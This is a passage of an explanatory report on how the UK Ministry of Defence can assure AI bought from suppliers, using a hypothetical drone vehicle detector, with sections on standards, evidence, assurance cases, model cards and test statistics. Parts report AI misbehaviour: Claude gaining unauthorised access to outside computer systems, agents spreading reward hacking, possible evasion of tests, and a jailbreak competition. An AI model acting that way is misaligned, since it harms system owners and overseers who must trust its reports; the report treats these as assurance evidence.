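The duties in JSP 936 fall on MOD staff, so the MOD needs something else to put in a supplier's contract. For systems that could kill or injure people, it uses Defence Standards. The MOD's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), or Defence Standard 00-056, covers the safety of a whole product, service or system. Its *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), or Defence Standard 00-055, covers the software and programmable hardware inside it. The current versions of their main parts are Issue 8 of 00-056 (October 2023) and Issue 5 of 00-055 (July 2021). JSP 936 names 00-055 as the primary standard for software, but warns that machine learning is the only kind of AI 00-055 addresses.

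The MOD had a form of assurance equivalence in 00-056 a year before it published JSP 936. Contractors must meet the standard whether a product is bespoke, off the shelf, modified or bought through a foreign military sale. A contractor that has worked to another standard must ensure that its safety management requirements are equivalent, and must produce equivalent evidence. If the other standard leaves a gap, the contractor must write extra safety requirements to fill it.

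This looks stricter than paragraph 198, which would let a buyer reach the same confidence from quite different evidence. "Equivalent evidence" need not mean identical documents, but it gives a supplier with poor records less room to argue. The Ministry of Defence also defines a safety requirement as one that contributes to a system's safety or to the evidence of its safety. The duty to produce test results can therefore be a safety requirement, and a detector that works perfectly could fail it if the supplier doesn't produce those results.

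Each company that bids must supply a table showing which clauses of 00-056 it will meet, which it will not, and why any alternative is acceptable. The MOD must agree to every deviation. In Issue 8 it also changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. Filling in the table might be the traffic company's first real encounter with military safety rules. The answers would show the Army which points will be hardest to argue while it can still choose another product.

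The 00-056 standard also affects how far a supplier must reduce risk below a fixed limit. The MOD's policy is to make risks to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a week of extra training on pictures of ambulances would cut the detector's errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If Army programmers had built the detector, they would have to do the extra training. If the traffic company refuses to retrain a product that it sells to hundreds of other customers, the Army could argue that the improvement is not practicable. The same rule would then allow the bought-in detector five times the error rate of the in-house one. To keep the two equivalent, the Army should judge what is practicable before it picks a supplier, when it can still make retraining a condition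 of the sale.

The munitions code lists six objectives for suppliers under 00-055. They must define safety requirements for the software, preserve the intent of those requirements as engineers break them into smaller ones, and demonstrate that the software satisfies them. They must also find and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including in how the software uses data, and deal with the safety consequences of software that adapts. Finally, although the code puts great weight on process, the standard behind it also requires suppliers' confidence in all this to be in proportion to the software's contribution to the system's risk.

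The MOD has no military standard for developing software of this kind, so a supplier proposes a civil one and explains how it will make up any difference from 00-055. The MOD has worked out how to apply three civil standards, one for industrial electronics and two for aircraft. Under the munitions code, any other choice needs an independent evaluation. The approved edition of the industrial standard dates from 2010, before deep learning became the main method of image recognition, so the Army and the traffic company would have to do a lot of interpretation to apply it. Under 00-055, a supplier may also propose alternative practices if it can justify them.

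According to the munitions code, people often forget to settle which civil standard the supplier will follow and how much safety evidence it will deliver before they sign a contract. When they forget, the evidence tends to be poor or missing. The code applies only to munitions, but there is no obvious reason why buyers of reconnaissance software would be more careful.

These standards are narrower than JSP 936. The personnel chatbot is outside 00-056 unless it poses a risk to life. Under 00-055, a contractor can stop, with the MOD's agreement, once it is clear that the software could not credibly contribute to a hazard or make one harder to control. The traffic company might claim this exemption by arguing that an analyst checks every label. That argument is weak, because an analyst who would otherwise have recognised the ambulance might accept a wrong label given with high confidence.

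### Measuring against the in-house baseline

So far this report has assumed that the Army knows what an in-house detector would have to achieve. But JSP 936, an "aiming point" with no scale of dependability, contains no public yardstick, and this was still a problem in 2026. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish minimum assurance thresholds for each of JSP 936's five risk levels. Suppliers and outside evaluators would then know what to aim for. CSIS also points out that the documents the MOD now uses describe each system on its own terms, so buyers have no common vocabulary for comparing products.

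Published thresholds would solve part of the problem. The MOD could announce, for example, that any use it rates as major needs independent testing at 95 percent confidence. But a table of thresholds could not set the limit of 1 in 1,000, which depends on how many ambulances the drones will see and who checks the labels. The MOD says it avoids prescription because AI technologies and development methods vary too much, and a published minimum could also tempt teams to do no more than it requires. On balance, CSIS is probably right, because the thresholds would also apply to in-house projects and suppliers could at least see the standard they are supposed to share.

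There is little public evidence of what in-house projects achieve. The best source is a Ministry of Defence (MOD) report from October 2025, which draws on annual statements by the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers. The MOD had appointed these officers in 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. They must support their statements with auditable evidence, but the MOD published only a summary, with no count of how many projects comply with JSP 936.

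The summary shows that progress was uneven. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so a sizeable minority apparently had not. A few were not yet using AI. The biggest challenge across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified people, and the MOD was still turning its policy into guidance for particular uses. It concluded that the level of governance in its organisations matched the amount of AI they used. The department was assessing its own management arrangements, and none of this shows whether an in-house detector would find nine vehicles in ten.

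In-house practice is not always ahead of industry. The MOD described some suppliers as exceptionally conscientious about responsible AI and said it wanted to learn from them. It also found that suppliers' abilities varied, and that some of its own organisations were not mature enough to be well-informed customers.

If in-house teams fall short of JSP 936, holding the traffic company to the level those teams reach in practice would not work, even if paragraph 198 allowed it. Nobody has published a measurement of that level, and each shortfall would be used to excuse the next. Holding only the company to the full text would be unfair and would give managers a reason unrelated to quality to build in-house.

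It would be better to apply the written requirements to both in-house and bought-in systems, and to treat gaps in the same way. Suppose the Army lets its own programmers field a detector before they have tested it in snow, on condition that nobody uses it in snow and that the snow trials finish by February. A company with the same gap should get the same concession on the same conditions. The Army can order its own programmers to meet the February deadline, but it would need a contract that lets it enforce the deadline on a company.

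The Army could avoid much of this argument by writing the specification before it decides whether to build or buy. The limits for vehicles and ambulances would then be based on the job rather than any particular product. Anyone who later wanted to relax them for a supplier would have to explain why Army programmers should not get the same relaxed limits.

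## What evidence a supplier must provide

Once the Army has a specification, the traffic company has to show that its detector meets it. If Army programmers had built the detector, they would already have most of the evidence in flight logs, code reviews and notes on failed experiments. The company may never have made such records, may have thrown them away, or may prefer not to share them. JSP 936 covers six kinds of evidence that matter for a purchase: the competence of the supplier's staff, the origin of its data, the product's known errors, the separation of training data from checking data, security, and the parts that came from somebody else.

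### Staff competence and the origin of the data

The duty to make suppliers show that they are competent comes from paragraph 200. For a safety-related model, the UK Ministry of Defence expects the right people, processes and experience, and evidence for the safety argument. An in-house manager would know who had trained the detector and could ask them why they made each choice. The supplier may struggle to show that it is competent if the two engineers who trained its model have left, and it may refuse to name its best people in case a rival hires them. Its staff may also be excellent engineers who have never had to think about a decoy tank.

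There is no precise in-house standard for judging the CVs of a supplier's staff, because the MOD had no set competency profiles for AI roles when it published JSP 936. Good CVs are also weak evidence about a product, since they show only that the team could have built a good one. They are more useful for deciding how far to trust the supplier's other evidence.

Paragraph 202 requires that provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it, be assured and documented for all data used to train and test the AI, including data from third parties. An in-house team would have logged each flight, each camera and the people who labelled the vehicles. The traffic company may have bought half its photographs from a mapping firm, which had bought them from others, and then paid a contractor abroad to draw boxes around the cars. Even if the company knows this history, it may not want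 to disclose it. One government official told researchers at The Alan Turing Institute that data provenance was the "biggest issue" with third-party AI, partly because worries about copyright and intellectual property stop suppliers from being fully open.

The MOD wants provenance records so that it can tell whether the data suits the job, whether an adversary has tampered with it, and whether using it is legal and ethical. If records are missing, a buyer's own trials can still show whether the detector suits the job. But they will probably not reveal tampering, and they cannot establish whether the mapping firm had the right to sell the photographs.

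### Errors, checking data and security

Under paragraph 165, every model meant for real use must come with information about its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Army programmers would have a list of the images their detector got wrong, and would remember assumptions nobody wrote down, such as the drone's flying height. The supplier has commercial reasons to keep its list short, because a long one would alarm customers and help competitors.

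An honest supplier may not know about its own product's errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The cases occurred during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some relevant files. It discovered this in August 2026 while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the discovery led it to the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

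*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, mentions another lapse. One of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic did not notice at the time. The traffic company has far fewer people looking for faults, so the Army should ask how it searched for errors as well as which ones it found. The Army should treat a short list of errors as a warning if the traffic company barely looked for them.

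Developers must also keep separate data for training, testing and verification. In the MOD's vocabulary, developers use test data to judge when they have trained a model enough, and a different team uses verification data to check the result. Many companies call the MOD's test data "validation data" and its verification data "test data". A supplier that promises it never tuned its model on the test data may therefore be making a stronger or different promise than the Army realises.

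An in-house team following JSP 936 would have all three sets and a record of who had used each. A small company may not have the staff for a separate verification team. It may also have trained the final version of the model on every photograph it owned to improve it, leaving none outside the training data.

A company can separate its training and verification data badly. Suppose it took 10,000 photographs on 40 flights and divided them at random. The same parked cars would appear in both sets, and the detector could score well by recognising them. Paragraph 160 recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, and including cases on and beyond the edge of the operating domain. The Army would need to see the photographs or the flight records to find this fault, but the company's licence may forbid it to share the photographs.

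The security analysis must cover ordinary risks, such as stolen data, as well as attempts to interfere with the AI itself. An enemy might paint a vehicle so that the detector misreads it, or might have put false labels in the training data. An in-house team would know who could have altered its images, and could ask the MOD's own specialists to attack the model. The traffic company has probably never tried anything similar. The official who called data provenance the biggest issue hoped that most companies were good at other kinds of testing, but thought "what they might be missing is this security stuff".

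Secrecy makes this evidence especially hard to exchange. A report on how to fool the detector would be valuable to an enemy, so a careful company will hesitate to share it. The MOD may also be unable to tell company staff without security clearance which tricks it expects an enemy to use. An in-house team with clearance has an advantage that a company cannot make up for by keeping better records.

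### Borrowed components

In-house teams have less of an advantage over suppliers with components, because Army programmers use open-source software too. Since they have to justify each library and check its output, they should at least have a list of the libraries they use. A supplier may not know everything inside its product, because one library often brings in a dozen others.

The MOD does not define the "compelling arguments" that paragraph 201 requires from suppliers who use borrowed software. For a library that resizes images for a detector, the supplier could compare its output with another library's on a few thousand photographs. The argument is much harder to make for a ready-made network that somebody else trained on unknown pictures, because there is no correct version to compare it with. The effort a supplier puts into the argument should depend on how much of the detector's behaviour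 comes from the component.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Counting the items provided would be misleading, because a missing item can weaken the evidence from another. Suppose the company provides five of the six items but not the provenance records. Nobody could then show that the verification photographs came from different flights from those used in training, so the company's score of 93 percent may partly reflect the system having memorized its training photographs.

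An assurance case makes these connections visible. Kapusta and colleagues, who come from the Pentagon's AI office, the MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, build one out of assurance claims. An assurance claim is a statement in which the people affected by the decision must have sufficient confidence before anyone can call the system assured. Developers divide a top claim about the whole system into smaller claims, decide what kinds of evidence each one needs, and settle how reviewers will judge that evidence. Part of an invented case for the detector might look like this:

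- **Top claim:** on the Army's drones, the detector will do its job without unacceptable risk.
  - **Claim:** it finds at least 90 percent of vehicles in each main condition.
    - The verification photographs resemble the Army's footage (evidence: camera and flight records).
    - The company did not train on them (evidence: dated records of each data set).
    - The scores are accurate (evidence: a separate team's results).
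  - **Claim:** an enemy cannot easily fool it (evidence: the security analysis and reports of attempted attacks).
  - **Claim:** borrowed components do not undermine the other claims (evidence: the component list and the checks on each component).

The case shows that flight records support the performance figure, so a reviewer who finds them missing knows which conclusion to doubt.

Kapusta and colleagues also want to bring together reviews that specialists normally carry out separately. In their example, security testers look for familiar vulnerabilities in a robot's software while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, but neither group asks whether a doctored camera image could make the robot move dangerously. The researchers expect developers to reuse documents from existing reviews, which should help a supplier that already has safety or security paperwork for its civil customers.

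The process that Kapusta and colleagues propose has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. It suits developers better than buyers because the second phase involves assessing the system, improving it and assessing it again until the responsible people accept the case. The buyer of a finished product can assess it but usually cannot improve it. Kapusta and colleagues describe each step only in outline and acknowledge that programmes would need more detail to apply the process.

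The Army should write the claims itself, based on its specification, and let the traffic company propose the evidence. The company would be unlikely to volunteer a claim about ambulances, because its customers have never asked about them.

### Model cards and system cards

Few commercial suppliers will already have a full assurance case. They are more likely to have a model card, a short standard document that records a model's purpose, performance, limits and risks. A system card does the same for the whole system around the model, including safeguards outside the model.

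In a January 2024 study for The Alan Turing Institute, Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald compared these documents with assurance cases and produced a system card for national security. Between June and September 2023, they reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They wanted to know how security bodies could judge AI that outsiders had helped to build, and what those bodies should ask of suppliers.

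Model cards were short, familiar and easy to compare. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, had already built a system called Bailo that stores them centrally and puts each one through a technical review and a policy review. But one official complained that people could "just write down an opinion on the model card", and the cards typically had no separate spaces for claims and evidence.

System cards covered more but had too little structure. Powell and Oswald gave the example of OpenAI's long system card for GPT-4, where a reader could easily be convinced by the evidence present and miss what was absent. Assurance cases put more pressure on suppliers to support their claims, but they took a lot of work to write and were hard to compare.

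The template that Powell and Oswald designed has six parts:

- **Summary:** what the system is, who is responsible for it, and the main concerns.
- **Mission and legal basis:** what the customer will use it for and under what powers. The customer completes this part without the supplier.
- **Supply chain:** who carried out each stage of development, a contact at each organisation, and the origin of the data, models, hardware and computing power.
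- **Performance and security:** results, the reasons for choosing each measure, and evidence such as reports of attempted attacks.
- **Ethics:** how the developers dealt with fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy.
- **Later review:** plans for training users, monitoring the system and updating the card.

One person fills in the card and someone else assesses it. Asking for the reasons behind each measure is particularly useful. The traffic company might report the share of cars it counts correctly in a whole photograph, where a missed car and a false alarm cancel out. That measure is good enough for planning a road, but it would hide errors that could endanger an army convoy.

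Powell and Oswald decided against requiring the same fixed set of tests for every product. They argued that security bodies should accept provably robust evidence from a supplier, even if they would have wanted it in another form for a system they had built themselves. This is very close to the idea behind paragraph 198. Their approach leaves the customer to decide what is robust, and the interviews did not settle the hardest cases. One official asked whether a supplier's failure to reveal the source of its training data should count as a red flag. Powell and Oswald replied only that customers need to work out their red lines, which will vary with the use.

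Twenty-eight interviews can identify problems but not show how common they are. Powell and Oswald also had not tried the template on a real product, and recommended trials as the next step.

By November 2024 the MOD had its own model card template and sets of assurance questions, but it shared them only internally, so suppliers were preparing answers without seeing the questions. The DAIC's AI Practitioner's Handbook improved this in early 2026 by providing templates for model cards and system cards. Whittaker reports that, under the handbook, a model card is not enough on its own. Teams also need data cards, which describe the data, and a system card that serves as a "single source of truth" about risks and environment. The handbook also maps the assurance process, showing what evidence each stage needs and how development teams should raise problems with senior officials. Suppliers can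 now at least produce documents in the form the MOD expects, although a well-completed template can still rest on weak evidence.

### What each level of access can support

A buyer who doubts a card can ask for access to the model itself or to the material behind it. Different kinds of access support different claims.

| Access | What a reviewer can do | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
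|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit inputs and record the answers | Performance on cases like those tried | Behaviour in other cases; how the supplier built the model |
| Documents | Read records and question staff | How the supplier built and checked the model | Whether the records are honest and complete |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Whether it adapts to military data; whether its safeguards survive retraining | Where the original data came from |
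| Weights | Run a fixed copy in private and calculate inputs that might fool it | Resistance to strong attacks; behaviour of that exact version | Where the data came from; some hidden triggers |
| Training data | Look for gaps, wrong labels and overlap with verification data | Coverage of the operating domain; independence of the supplier's tests | How the finished model behaves |

More technical access does not replace documents. An Army team with the detector's weights could attack it for a month without learning whether the company had a right to the training photographs. Even with the photographs, the team would need some proof that the company had trained the detector only on those.

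Testing outputs is much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it cannot. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the company's online interface. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, so METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. A little extra information from Anthropic helped METR judge that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

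This limit matters little for the detector, because the Army mainly needs to know that it is good enough, but it matters a great deal if a supplier claims that a general-purpose model cannot do something dangerous.

Documents are more useful when the reviewer can ask questions about them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the full text as well as the redacted one, and METR could interview staff. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it read five passages that were not in the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The traffic company's engineers might mention in conversation that they threw out all the photographs taken in rain, which nobody had thought to write on the card.

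Fine-tuning would let the Army see whether the detector can learn to recognise vehicles under netting. But fine-tuning changes the model, which can lose abilities it had before, so paragraph 172 requires tests of its old abilities as well as its new ones.

Companies guard weights and training data most closely because a competitor with a copy could reproduce much of the product. Powell and Oswald suggest letting auditors examine such material in a trusted setting, such as escrow, where a neutral party holds it. The Army could avoid some arguments by asking only for the access it needs to support its claims. For example, it has little reason to demand the weights of a tool that translates canteen notices.

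### When the supplier has bought its model

A supplier that builds on someone else's foundation model may have little more access to that model than the MOD has. *NOVA™ Model Card* (Kennedy-Long, 2026) describes one such product, a British platform for defence training that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to generate text and a service called Pinecone to look up relevant documents.

If an MOD team considering such a product asks where the training data came from, the supplier can account for the documents it put into the look-up service, but almost certainly not for the text on which Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic knows much more, but it has commercial reasons not to disclose it and may have no contract with the MOD. Nobody can give the full answer, because even Anthropic may know only which website a page came from, and not who wrote it or whether somebody planted it there.

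Paragraph 202 has no exception for this situation. Read literally, it would rule out nearly every product that contains a leading foundation model, including one an in-house team built on Claude. The gap is therefore a reason to favour in-house work only if the in-house team has trained its own model.

The approach in paragraph 201 is more practical because it allows the supplier to argue that the borrowed model has not undermined confidence in the product. The training platform's supplier might argue that an instructor approves every document, that each answer can be compared with its source, and that a mistake in a lesson plan would do limited harm. This argument could well be convincing for lesson plans, but it would be much weaker for software that recommended targets, where the person approving the answer might have seconds to decide.

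The supplier should also pass on what the developer has disclosed about the model's errors, state exactly which version of the model it uses, and test the complete product. Test results for Claude do not automatically apply to a product that adds document search to it. Powell and Oswald quote a warning from Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, who study accountability in AI supply chains, that statistical guarantees may fail when developers combine systems. The developers of the different components may also have planned for different attackers.

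In NOVA's *JSP 936 V1.1*, the supplier assesses its own compliance with the directive. It marks human control, security and a defined operating domain as "Met", and user training as pending. It cites documents for security and the operating domain, and a platform feature for human control. The table shows a reviewer where to look, but "Met" is the supplier's claim, and the reviewer would still have to read the documents and try the feature to find the evidence. The model card also says it is required under JSP 936's cover note, but the note only lists a template model card among the MOD's early guidance.

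NOVA's model card includes a notice that the platform helped write it and that a named person approved the contents. One official in the Turing Institute study worried that automated model cards relieve people of the responsibility to consider what else to include. A model that drafts its own card can produce a fluent description of its known weaknesses, but it has no special means of identifying unknown ones.

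### How METR checked Anthropic's safety claims

The MOD team could look further up the supply chain, at what the foundation model's developer says about safety and whether any outsider has checked it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning AI acting on aims its developers did not intend. The section is organised much like an assurance case, with eight numbered claims. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and supports this with four smaller claims. The section lists limitations too, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

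In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

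An assurance case for a product built on Claude should name the models that METR considered and include METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic as well as its verdict. The reasons are the most important part, because the next model may no longer be limited in ability, whereas good safeguards might carry over.

The reviewers did not examine Anthropic's evidence independently, so they could not confirm that the report described it fairly. The internal version of the report did help. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An MOD team that relies on a public system card could be misled in the same way, and should ask whether a fuller version exists.

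Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. An earlier review had more effect on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

METR had much more access for two assessments that it published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. It agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence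 that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, though METR was able to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Better access gave METR stronger grounds for its conclusions but left readers less able to check them. The MOD could ask to see such evidence in confidence, but a small contractor that buys Claude through an ordinary subscription could not obtain it.

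*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. These are good reasons for the MOD not to treat METR as it would a regulator. But METR published criticisms that Anthropic could have blocked, so its reviews are worth more than the company's own word.

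Even if METR had been fully independent, its reviews would have addressed a different question from the MOD's. METR considered whether Claude might contribute to a catastrophe, but did not assess whether Claude can summarise British doctrine accurately for a class of young officers. Its reviews could support one claim in the training platform's assurance case, and the supplier would have to find evidence for the other claims.

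## What independent testing can establish

To establish whether the vehicle detector works on the Army's drones, somebody other than the supplier has to run it on new footage and count what it gets right. No review of a foundation model can show this. The Army can run the test itself or use third-party assurance, which means evaluation by an organisation that is neither the supplier nor the buyer. Testing suits the buyer of a finished product because it requires almost nothing from the supplier's records. Testers can also examine a purchased detector and an in-house one in exactly the same way.

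### Testing across the operating domain

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to demonstrate that AI works across its whole operating domain, and recommends that they measure how much of the domain their tests cover. The Army's specification includes four seasons, three kinds of terrain, and vehicles with and without netting, for a total of 24 combinations. A random sample of Army video would probably contain hundreds of trucks on summer farmland and hardly any under netting in a snowy wood. Testers therefore have to collect the rare combinations deliberately, then weight the results by how often each combination occurs on real missions.

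This is where the military delta shows up in numbers. Suppose the traffic company reports that its detector finds 95 percent of vehicles in clear daylight, and the Army's own test confirms it. Suppose also that 30 percent of missions involve smoke or camouflage, and that the detector finds only 60 percent of vehicles in those conditions. These figures are illustrative. If every mission films about the same number of vehicles, the overall detection rate is:

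0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 60 = 66.5 + 18 = 84.5 percent

That is below the required 90 percent, although the company reported its own result honestly. Even a perfect score in clear weather would raise the overall rate only to 88 percent. To reach 90 percent overall, the detector would have to find just over 78 percent of vehicles in smoke or camouflage, and it would still fail the specification, which requires 90 percent in each main condition.

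The 30 percent share of missions with smoke or camouflage could also change. Enemy units that notice the drones missing camouflaged vehicles will put up more netting. If the share doubled, the overall rate would fall to 74 percent without any change in the detector.

The example also shows a gap in the specification, which mentions netting but not smoke. The Army would have to add smoke to the operating domain or forbid crews to rely on the detector in smoke. It should make the same choice for a detector written by its own programmers.

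### Edge cases and unfamiliar inputs

An edge case is an unusual but realistic input near the limits of the operating domain, such as an ambulance at dusk with mud over its markings. JSP 936 requires tests of these cases and of the limits themselves. The MOD also requires teams to involve users in testing, which should help because a drone pilot will think of situations that a programmer would not.

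Testers choose edge cases because they are difficult, so the results do not belong in the overall average. The results are more useful for finding where the operating domain really ends. "Daylight", for example, is vague, so testers could fly over the same parked vehicles every ten minutes as the sun goes down and record when detection drops below 90 percent. If that happens forty minutes before sunset, the Army should stop relying on the detector by then, even if the company advertises it for use until dark.

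The Army needs to know whether the detector fails safely outside the domain. A detector built for daylight may not reliably register that a scene is unfamiliar, and could confidently label a thermal image of cattle as a column of trucks. Testers could run it on 500 clips of fog and darkness and count how often it stops labelling and warns the analyst. They would also have to count false warnings in good weather, since a detector that always warned would get a perfect score on those clips.

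What counts as safe depends on who is relying on the system. The MOD asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe", by stopping in a harmless state, or "fail operational", by continuing to work despite the fault. The detector can stop if an analyst has time to watch the video unaided, but for a convoy already on the move, a blank screen might be more dangerous than doubtful labels with a warning.

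Nobody can test every input outside the domain, because no complete list exists. JSP 936 sets a more practical limit by requiring assurance for excursions from the domain that a team may reasonably expect. For an army, these include excursions caused by an enemy.

### Hostile interference

An enemy looks for the inputs most likely to make a system fail, so an error rate measured on ordinary footage is a poor guide to how the system will perform under attack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports a November 2026 competition in which volunteers tried to make 24 AI models break their safety rules. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3 percent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance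 of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent.

Those attackers typed messages to language models, while an attack on a vehicle detector may require paint, netting or decoys. The Army's testers could lay printed patterns over a truck to see whether the detector still finds it. They could also paint an ambulance's markings on a supply truck, because some enemies would do this even though the law of war forbids it.

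The test report should state who carried out the attacks, how long they had and what access they had to the model. "We could not fool it" is weak evidence if one person tried for an afternoon, and much stronger if five specialists with a copy of the model's weights tried for a month. The in-house detector should face the same attackers for the same length of time, so that the Army is comparing the two products rather than the effort spent attacking them.

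### Performance in the final system

A detector that does well on an office computer may do worse on a drone. The radio link compresses the video, the engine shakes the camera, and a small processor may have to skip frames. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to analyse, understand and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the final system. The Army could run the same 2,000 recorded encounters on both the company's computer and the drone's hardware. If detection fell from 92 to 87 percent, the Army would know that the hardware caused the drop, because the images were the same in both tests.

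The final system also includes the analysts. The earlier estimate that about one mislabelled ambulance a year would get past them assumed that they catch nine in ten of the detector's mistakes. Checking this in normal use would take years, because such mistakes are rare. Testers could instead plant 100 false labels among real ones, without telling the analysts which they were. If the analysts caught 90, their true catch rate would probably be between 82 and 95 percent, so the number of errors getting through could be anywhere from about half the original estimate to nearly double it. The planted errors have to resemble the detector's real ones, since obvious errors would inflate the measured catch rate.

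Testing parts separately is especially risky when a product contains several AI agents, meaning programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest.

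Vaid controlled what each agent saw, so the results are good evidence that what the agents saw caused the cheating. They do not show how often agents would cheat in a military planning tool. But if a dozen agents in such a tool share their drafts, finding no cheating by one agent working alone would be weak evidence about the group.

Testers can use simulation to create situations too rare or dangerous to stage. The *AI Joint Challenge* from Singapore's Open Innovation Network asks for ways to confront uncrewed vehicles with unexpected events, including hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the vehicle's real equipment operates in a simulated world. The organisers want solutions within 12 months, so they presumably think existing tools fall short. JSP 936 advises care with synthetic data because AI can respond to features that people would not notice. For example, a detector might learn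 to recognise simulated smoke by its unnaturally smooth edges and then miss trucks in real smoke.

### How many trials are enough

The limit on mislabelling protected vehicles, fewer than 1 in 1,000, is much harder to test than the 90 percent detection rate because the failures are so rare. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials, each an encounter with a protected vehicle, and the detector's true rate of mislabelling these vehicles as military is *p*. The detector's chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, so its chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

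If the testers see no failures, they can ask how high the failure rate could be before such a clean run became unlikely. For 95 percent confidence, they find the rate at which it would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any higher failure rate would make the clean run less likely, so this value of *p* is the 95 percent upper limit. When *n* is large, it is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

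To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the Army needs 2,995 trials without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 4,740 trials, and with two, about 6,300. Finding only 29 vehicles in a row would be enough to show a detection rate above 90 percent.

The Army should decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,740 trials. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then have about a 7.6 percent chance of passing under one rule or the other, instead of the intended 5 percent.

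A good product can also fail a test by chance. A detector that mislabels only 1 protected vehicle in 5,000 is five times better than the specification requires, yet it has only a 55 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. Its chance of passing rises to about 75 percent in a test of 4,740 trials that allows one failure. The longer test is fairer to good suppliers, but the extra flights cost money. If the Army lets its own programmers retest after an unlucky failure, it should let the company do so too, with new footage each time.

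All these figures depend on the trials being independent. Two minutes of video at 25 frames a second contain 3,000 frames, which would be enough to prove the limit if each frame were an independent trial. But if every frame shows the same ambulance on the same road, a detector that gets the first frame right will probably get most of the others right too, and the Army would learn very little about how it handles other ambulances.

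Different vehicles filmed on one flight also share the same light, weather and camera. Survey statisticians allow for such similarities by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. If the Army records 3,000 encounters on 100 flights, 30 on each, and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9 and the test is equivalent to only about 770 independent trials. This correction is rough for very rare failures, but it suggests that a test with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 260, which is far short of the requirement.

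Testing for rarer failures soon becomes impractical. If the drones film 200 protected vehicles a week, 2,995 encounters take 15 weeks, even if every encounter counts as independent. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take almost three years, and below 1 in 100,000 would take 29 years. Staged encounters could speed this up, but reusing the same few borrowed ambulances would make the trials less independent. An update to the detector could also require restarting the count.

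Army programmers could not rule out very rare failures by testing alone either. They would have to rely partly on what they knew about the training data and the design, which the buyer of a finished product may not know. Testing can therefore make up for missing records quite well for common failures, but poorly for rare and disastrous ones.

### The AI Model Arena

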